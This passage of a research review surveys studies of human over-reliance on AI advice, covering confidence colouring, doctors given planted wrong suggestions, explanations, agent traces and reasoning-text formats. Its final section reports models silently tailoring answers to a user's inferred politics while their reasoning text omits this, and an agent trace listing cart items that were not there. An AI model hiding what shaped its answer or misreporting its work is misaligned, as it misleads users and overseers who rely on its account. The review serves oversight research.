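Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer on the last pair and all 27 followed it, an over-reliance rate of 100% by the definition used here. The other 24 received correct information and chose correctly. Many of the people who got the wrong answer had pasted the whole question into the tool, while those who asked about the cars in several smaller steps got the right figures. None of the 27 asked again about the car or the measurement. Afterwards, people with the AI tool rated its results just as reliable as people with ordinary search rated theirs.

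In the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a version of the tool built on GPT-3, an older model they chose because it provided the probability of each token. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the red but not the green.

| Display | Accuracy on the difficult pair |
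|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people with coloured displays who opened with a single question covering the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was wrong. With plain text, hardly anyone followed up in either case. The coloured displays therefore caused some unnecessary checking, but much more useful checking. This fits the earlier model of when a check is worthwhile, because red figures made an error seem more likely and showed people where to look, and a second question took only seconds.

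However, the setup helped people catch errors. The researchers had given the tool the true measurements for everything except the first question about the difficult pair. As a result, the colours indicated errors more reliably than a model's raw probabilities normally would, and a follow-up question usually produced the right figure. A real chatbot may just repeat its mistake when asked again. Even with this help, about half of the people who saw a wrong answer in the coloured displays did not follow it up.

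### Confidence in one's own performance

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback on the answers weakened but did not remove it. Someone who has absorbed a system's confidence has less reason to check the next answer, even if it has no label.

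Koch also describes two preregistered studies by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in which 246 and 452 participants solved logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most. With the language model, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so people at every skill level overestimated themselves.

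These studies did not vary how confident the AI seemed, so they cannot show that its tone caused the overestimates. People often overrate their performance even without AI. Participants may simply have judged their work by the polished output, which looked much the same whether or not the reasoning was sound.

People who overestimate their own ability can also rely on AI too little. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which such participants tended to dismiss AI advice they should have taken. The two results may reflect different stages of the work. People who are sure of themselves before they see the advice may ignore it, while people who have already used the AI may credit themselves with its answers.

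### From quiz questions to ordinary use

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than it is for most people now. In the medical and puzzle experiments, it was wrong on half of the questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions across the full range of model confidence, which reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% on a large sample of trivia to 63% on the questions participants saw. Such high error rates make warnings look more useful than they would be in practice.

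Take an invented warning system that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and apply it to 1,000 answers.

| Accuracy of the AI | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |
| 95% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |

The warning system is equally good in both rows. Participants in the experiment would find that nearly every flag was correct, but at work seven flags in ten would be false alarms, and people might reasonably start to ignore them. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether they would.

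High error rates could also make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, in which case the experiments would understate over-reliance. This is less likely when participants never learn which answers were wrong. Some participants given false information about the 4Runner had just seen several correct comparisons, which is closer to ordinary experience with a good system, and all of them followed the false one.

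The stakes were also low. Kim and colleagues paid participants a flat $5 for about 20 minutes' work and point out that people may behave differently when worried about their own symptoms. They also caution that their results, from English speakers in the United States, may not apply in other languages and cultures, where the same hedge could come across as politeness or incompetence.

The age of the models matters more for some results than for others. The discrimination gap that Steyvers and colleagues measured depends on how three old models wrote their explanations, and a newer model whose explanations convey its uncertainty more accurately could narrow it. Fregosi and colleagues used a script, and Colombatto and Fleming used simulated agents, so better models don't make those results obsolete. But people's beliefs about AI can also change. Colombatto and Fleming planned their first five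 experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when few participants could have had much experience with chatbots, and their results suggest that perceived confidence depends on how accurate people believe a system to be. As AI systems become more accurate, people may see them as more confident, including on the answers they still get wrong.

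## Trials with doctors who received wrong AI advice

Most participants in those experiments had no expertise in the questions they answered. Doctors should be harder to mislead, because they can compare an AI's advice with what they see on a scan or hear from a patient. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond.

### Does experience protect doctors?

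Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast scans. The radiologists believed an AI product had suggested a rating for each scan, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

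When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

Dratsch and colleagues compared right AI suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. The 60-point fall in accuracy among inexperienced radiologists therefore reflects both losing good advice and receiving bad advice. For example, if they would have rated 60% of cases correctly without AI, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and the right ones raised it by about 20.

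*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. The last two columns of the table cover scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, so "unremarkable" was the better rating.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
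|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, though each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. The contrast with mammography may also be due to the task, because an expert can examine a marked blood vessel and dismiss it, while a suggested BI-RADS category gives no particular spot to check.

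Experts may resist wrong advice because they recognise it, or because they are less willing to take any advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests both reasons apply. Professors accepted the AI's recommendation 65.8% of the time when it disagreed with their first diagnosis, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. But the AI was usually right in these disagreements. When the professors rejected its recommendation, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

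Whether the advice is correct can matter more than who receives it. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, had 223 physicians and nurses judge from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin at a wound, first alone and then with recommendations from an image-recognition model. Longer work experience multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.89 and strong unaided performance by 2.44, while a correct recommendation multiplied them by 10. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy, and the overall effect of introducing the AI was unclear. Participants' trust in AI had no significant effect on their accuracy, which is another reason not to rely on trust questionnaires.

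### Physicians trained to question AI

Medical experience doesn't teach doctors how language models fail, so a course on AI might protect them better. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for a trial that appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

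Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

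Accounts of the trial differ on the comparison group. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a summary of a talk, Qazi describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians". The preprint and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* both describe a comparison with error-free AI advice, which must be correct because every physician in the trial was offered AI advice. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice, but not that they did worse than they would have done alone.

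The 14-point average also understates the effect on the altered cases. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points, which is large given that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, or the same 14 that trained physicians lost. The course did not make physicians immune to wrong AI advice, but it may still be worth taking. Qazi's summary reports an earlier trial in which AI-literacy training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. That is evidence that training helps doctors benefit from AI, but rejecting its errors is a different skill. The later trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested whether a prompt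 to be more careful helps physicians who have already had such training.

### Explanations attached to a diagnosis

An explanation of wrong AI advice could help a doctor find the mistake or make it more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of AI advice in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. The researchers kept the model's own errors and did not add any.

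The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the list's first diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
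| Step-by-step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations help doctors recognise errors. Their results support this only when the explanations are compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the step-by-step explanations and the short answer. The AI's diagnoses were also right more often in the step-by-step version. The researchers still found an advantage for this version after adjusting for that difference, but they found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases on which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong.

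Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the rates for the list were high because five named options look complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. Length probably doesn't explain the result, since the lists and the step-by-step explanations were both about 200 words long. But GPT-4 made only four to seven errors per format, and not always on the same cases, so some of the list's errors may have been ones that radiologists would have made anyway.

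Better explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which Song and colleagues gave ten readers 100 chest cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Higher-quality rationales lowered the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79), but raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one (1.71). In one case, the model argued convincingly and in detail for the wrong tumour, and four of five readers accepted its suggestion. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

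### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the doctor saw nothing, so the researchers could count how often doctors matched suggestions they had never seen.

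| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when displayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 16 points |

Doctors who did not see the assistant's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake 40% of the time, so displaying it probably did not cause all 29 errors in the other group. The remaining difference might be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate is 17 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. If the difference is real, it is worrying, because displaying a suggestion increased agreement by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, which would mean that the doctors were not distinguishing good advice from bad at all.

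The doctors still did better with the assistant overall, with the share of consultations in which one of their three diagnoses was correct rising from 62.3% to 74.6%. Accuracy rose by 43.9 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 7.7 points on the easiest. Some of this contrast may be an artefact, because the researchers classed a case as hard if unaided doctors in the same trial had done badly on it, which could partly have been bad luck. Doctors also could not look anything up in either condition, which favoured the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

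### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice and choose which doctors see them. If those doctors make worse decisions than the others, the difference is hard to explain by anything except the bad advice.

Experiments with planted errors can estimate how much wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy, but they don't show how often doctors will be misled in practice, because the researchers choose the error rate. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the cases for one group. The error rate affects whether the advice helps overall. Suppose right advice raises doctors' accuracy from 75% to 85%, and wrong advice lowers it from 50% to 20%. If 5% of the advice is wrong, then in 1,000 cases doctors gain 95 correct diagnoses and lose 15. They lose more than they gain only if over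 25% of the advice is wrong.

Even the estimated loss in accuracy may not carry over to practice. An AI's own errors probably cluster in difficult cases, where doctors also do badly alone, so wrong advice lowers their accuracy less. A planted error can mislead a doctor on a case they would have got right. But an AI's own errors may be more plausible than invented ones. Doctors who read written cases also cannot examine the patient, order another test or wait a week to see what happens, and no patient is harmed if they are wrong.

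Sánchez also cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. These trials may therefore partly measure how doctors respond to any advice, and a fair assessment of an AI system would compare it with the fallible colleague a doctor might otherwise ask.

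Experiments with planted wrong suggestions can also miss the harm done when an AI fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers, who looked at 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They also looked at these scans slightly less closely when using the tool. But they did better with the tool on healthy scans that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it.

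The tool attached suspicion scores to its marks, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have flagged. The tool made the errors itself, but the researchers chose a set of cases in which it missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the study is weak evidence of how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

### Real patients

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias at two hospitals in western China in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Their trial involved 2,069 participants, mostly patients, and 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the participants talked to a chatbot before the appointment, and it wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for people who had used the chatbot without staff support and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't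 used it.

The researchers then trained a program to tell whether a doctor's notes came from a consultation with a chatbot report. They used a sample of 876 notes, and the program did no better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments doctors recorded. This is some evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions.

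The trial is weak evidence about over-reliance because the researchers did not measure what doctors did when a report was wrong. If most reports were right, a doctor who followed all of them would write much the same notes as a good doctor who ignored them. More than a quarter of the sampled notes from chatbot consultations contained no diagnosis to compare. Copying was also difficult because doctors saw the report only on the patient's phone, for an average of 15 seconds. The doctors did think the reports influenced them. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

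The best evidence that the gains can outweigh the harm comes from breast screening. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would include many that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI missed them, but they found more in total.

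Language models have a less consistent record on open-ended diagnosis. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently lost points mainly by not using good advice. Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in the effort of checking. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose may take as much reasoning as making one.

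## User studies of explanations, reasoning text and action logs

Most explanations give reasons for an answer, which can make a wrong answer look better without giving the reader any way to test it. Fluent prose can be hard to check, and a useful explanation should make checking easier. Researchers have shown people explanations, reasoning text and logs of agents' actions, for both right and wrong answers, and counted how often people could tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

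### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants themselves. Adding explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, so the explanations did not improve participants' decisions overall.

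*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. In the study, 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16 judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible. GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote the explanations using ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. The table divides the claims by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was right.

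| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Two explanations, for and against | 73% | 56% | not compared |

People who saw only the explanation had an over-reliance rate of 65%. People who saw only the claim got 51% of the same items wrong, so the explanation added about 14 percentage points.

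Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then listing facts that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would take away the clue readers relied on most.

The average results do not show this problem. Compared with the passages, the explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong, so it is better on average if it is right more than 19/27, or about 70%, of the time. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, explanations from a model that was right 95% of the time would beat the passages by about 7 points, and people would need less than half the time. They would still accept 65% of the model's errors.

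Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's route easier to check.

The effort of checking explains much of the difference between these results. A route drawn on a maze reduces that effort, because following a line is easier than finding one. A reader with no sources still cannot test an unfamiliar claim after reading a paragraph about it. The paragraph mainly makes an error seem less likely, which gives the reader a reason to check less. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) similarly argues that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

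The effort of checking does not fully explain over-reliance, though. The group given both the passages and the explanation saw them on the same screen and spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. Reading a verdict may have affected how they read the evidence, although groups of 16 are too small to be sure.

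When participants saw arguments for both sides instead of a single verdict, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the misleading items but fell from 87% to 73% on the others. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranked third when the researchers asked it to support the claim, and correctly wrote that he ranked fifth when they asked it to refute the claim. A reader without a source had no good way to choose between the two fluent paragraphs.

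### What people missed in an agent's trace

An agent that browses the web gives users far more than a paragraph to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each on how well users can check the work of Magentic-UI. The aquarium task came from the first study. The researchers call Magentic-UI's display of plan, action descriptions and screenshots a trace. Strictly speaking, only the screenshots belong to an action log, because the model writes the descriptions.

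Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once, as people might when they leave an agent working in the background. Some runs ended early because of time or technical problems. Among the rest, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to price the aquarium passes.

In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the page. A list of actions doesn't show the actions an agent should have taken but didn't, or the assumptions it made. For example, the agent priced the aquarium tickets for people from outside Washington State, and only two participants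 noticed.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and several opened the trace only if something in the answer looked wrong. Checking this way saves effort, but it misses wrong answers that look plausible, such as an estimated ticket price. Those who read the trace found it long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a moment.

Participants also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed that the agent had found five of the six recipes but decided that five was "probably good enough". A simple count of accepted errors would not distinguish this choice from a failure to check.

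### Flowchart, citations or a checklist

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary, all made by hand from finished runs that used GPT-4o:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined in sequence.
- The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
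- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one completed, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants used each design to judge two wrong answers and one right answer. They could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as correct on some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer | Average preference rank (lower is better) |
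|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 2.08 |

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers, and participants' comments suggest why. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had been reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart shows the process, so it draws attention to the part of the work most likely to look sensible, even when the agent has followed a good plan but misread a page.

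Knowing the process helped some participants. One caught an error because the flowchart lacked the required step of checking whether a reviewer had a child. With the specification, some participants felt lost and returned to the original trace to find out what the agent had done. This happened eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. The specification may therefore have worked partly because people went back to the evidence, and partly because they spent longer on each answer.

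These comparisons are weak evidence. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by six judgements. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Eight of the twelve participants had already taken part in the first study.

Participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference, with an average rank of 3.00. The eight who also ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put it first, with an average rank of 2.00, because of its detail.

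### A quicker display and more confident mistakes

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification and tested it on 12 new participants. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant highlighted text and screenshots. The agent now ran on GPT-5. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, with two right and two wrong in each set. They could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

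The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
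| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

The new display saved about 40 seconds when people found an error, but it hardly changed how often they judged answers correctly. Counts worked out from the published averages show 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, an over-reliance rate of 46%. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, so the improvement came entirely from lower under-reliance.

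The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who had accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who had accepted a right one. That doubt might lead someone to look again or ask a colleague. With the new display, people were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they had accepted than about the right ones.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace listed it as complete, even if it was not. An automatic version would have the same weakness if it based its ticks on the agent's own account. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". Participants also tended to check the parts of a task that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. As with the maze explanations, the new display made checking easier, but it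 did not make a check more likely to catch the error.

The study had only 12 participants, so its estimates of these effects are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made people noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had used agents before. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may well miss more than 46% of the errors.

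### Which form of reasoning text is easiest to check?

A model can also lay out its reasoning text in many ways. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in all six, and the researchers kept only the 27 problems on which every version reached the right answer. They inserted a single mistake into some of the texts. Fifty people looked for the mistakes, rated how much they would rely on the reasoning and chose the format they liked best.

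| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct text | Mistakes located | Reliance rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority vote of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
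| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The most popular format, in which the model sets out a plan and then carries it out, was among the worst for finding mistakes. People located only 57.1% of them, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step text. This resembles the flowchart result. The plan usually looks sensible, which may make readers less critical of the steps that follow, though the experiment did not test this.

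Lim and colleagues see another mismatch between preference and performance in the format that splits a task into smaller problems. Participants most often chose it as the best format for locating errors, yet it produced the most false alarms. Their choice was partly justified, because they located 90.5% of the mistakes when using it. A format that makes readers more suspicious tends to lead them to find more mistakes and raise more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error would be.

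In the error-finding task, each participant read each format only once. The rates are therefore based on at most 50 readings per format, divided between correct and altered texts. A few readings could account for the difference in false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem six times in a random order, so someone who had just read a correct version could find the mistake in the next one by comparing them, which users cannot normally do.

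These texts averaged fewer than four steps, while real reasoning text can reach a hundred. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built ReasonDiag, a tool for these longer texts. It splits the reasoning into sentences, looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It then marks suspect sentences in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them.

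ReasonDiag's automatic checker finds most errors but raises many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 reasoning texts with 1,171 checkable sentences. Its recall, the share of real errors it flagged, was 0.801, and its precision, the share of flags that marked a real error, was 0.306. GPT-5 with a simple error-finding prompt had lower recall (0.658) and higher precision (0.432). If 10 of a text's 100 checkable sentences were wrong, a checker with ReasonDiag's rates would flag about 26 sentences, 8 of them real errors. A reader who trusted it could examine 26 sentences instead of 100, but would have no reason to look at the two errors it missed.

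Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two reasoning texts and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Nobody worked from the plain text for comparison, so the ratings show that people liked the tool, not that they found more errors with it. High ratings are weak evidence that the tool improves accuracy, because people's confidence did not match their accuracy in the specification study.

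One of the cases does show that tracing a claim back through the text can reveal doubt that is missing from the last few steps. DeepSeek-R1, an older model, had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 and give his number of at-bats. Early in its reasoning, it gave some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated them as fact, although the model had found no new evidence.

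*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reviews several other recent studies with similar results. Fernandes and colleagues found that when people saw reasoning text, they thought more highly of their experience but performed no better. Nguyen and colleagues highlighted the supporting facts in a model's reasoning, which helped people recognise right answers but also made some wrong answers more persuasive.

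### Readable text that omits what influenced the answer

In all these studies, participants could examine the material that contained the error. A better layout cannot help if the text omits the important influence on the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it records what shaped the answer. Text can be clear, orderly and even correct in every sentence without being faithful.

A common test is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it when its answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this test to 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The hint suggested that the user was liberal or conservative. It was either a short summary of the user's views or raw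 material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an agent searches an inbox.

The researchers counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the hint. They then asked two questions. F is the share of answers that followed the user's apparent preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning text recorded a decision to do so. The share of all answers that followed the preference without saying so is

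silent share = F × (1 − V).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those say so, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

Across the 15 models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the type of hint and how it reached the model. Every model was less likely to record the decision when the hint came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and the share of answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. Every model was also less likely to record the decision when it had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it.

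This is awkward for people who use agents, because agents get much of their information through tools. Suppose someone asks an assistant with access to their email for a neutral assessment of a local vote. The action log would show that the assistant had read the emails, and the reasoning text might cover only the merits of the proposal. The user couldn't learn from either that the assessment leaned towards their own opinion because of what was in the inbox. Asking again without the emails could reveal this influence, just as removing last year's notice could show whether the wrong deadline came from it.

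Gema and colleagues also used GPT-5.6-Luna as a stand-in for an attentive reader, to test how much the reasoning text helped it judge whether answers were tailored to the user. Given the conversation, the answer and the reasoning, its discrimination was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The reasoning text accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02 of this when the hints were in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when they were in tool results. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, gained slightly more from the reasoning (0.020 to 0.027), and did so for both kinds of hint. People might use the text differently, but they would have to get much more from it than GPT-5.6-Luna did before it could be a dependable guide.

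Telling models to name the source of every relevant fact and explain how it affected the answer did not reliably narrow the gap between the two routes. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models disclosed hints in the user's message less often.

The exact rates depend on which model judges the texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled whether each text recorded a decision to follow the preference. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, labeled more texts as recording such a decision for every model, but the main patterns were the same. The criterion is also strict, because a text that mentions the user's politics without stating a decision to follow them counts as silent. Some of these texts would still give a careful reader a clue.

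Many users never see the original reasoning text. According to Conklin and North, OpenAI provides summaries and hides the original text, while the interfaces for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show it. Users who read only a summary depend on both the model's account of its reasoning and the summary of that account being complete.

### When training discourages a model from mentioning shortcuts

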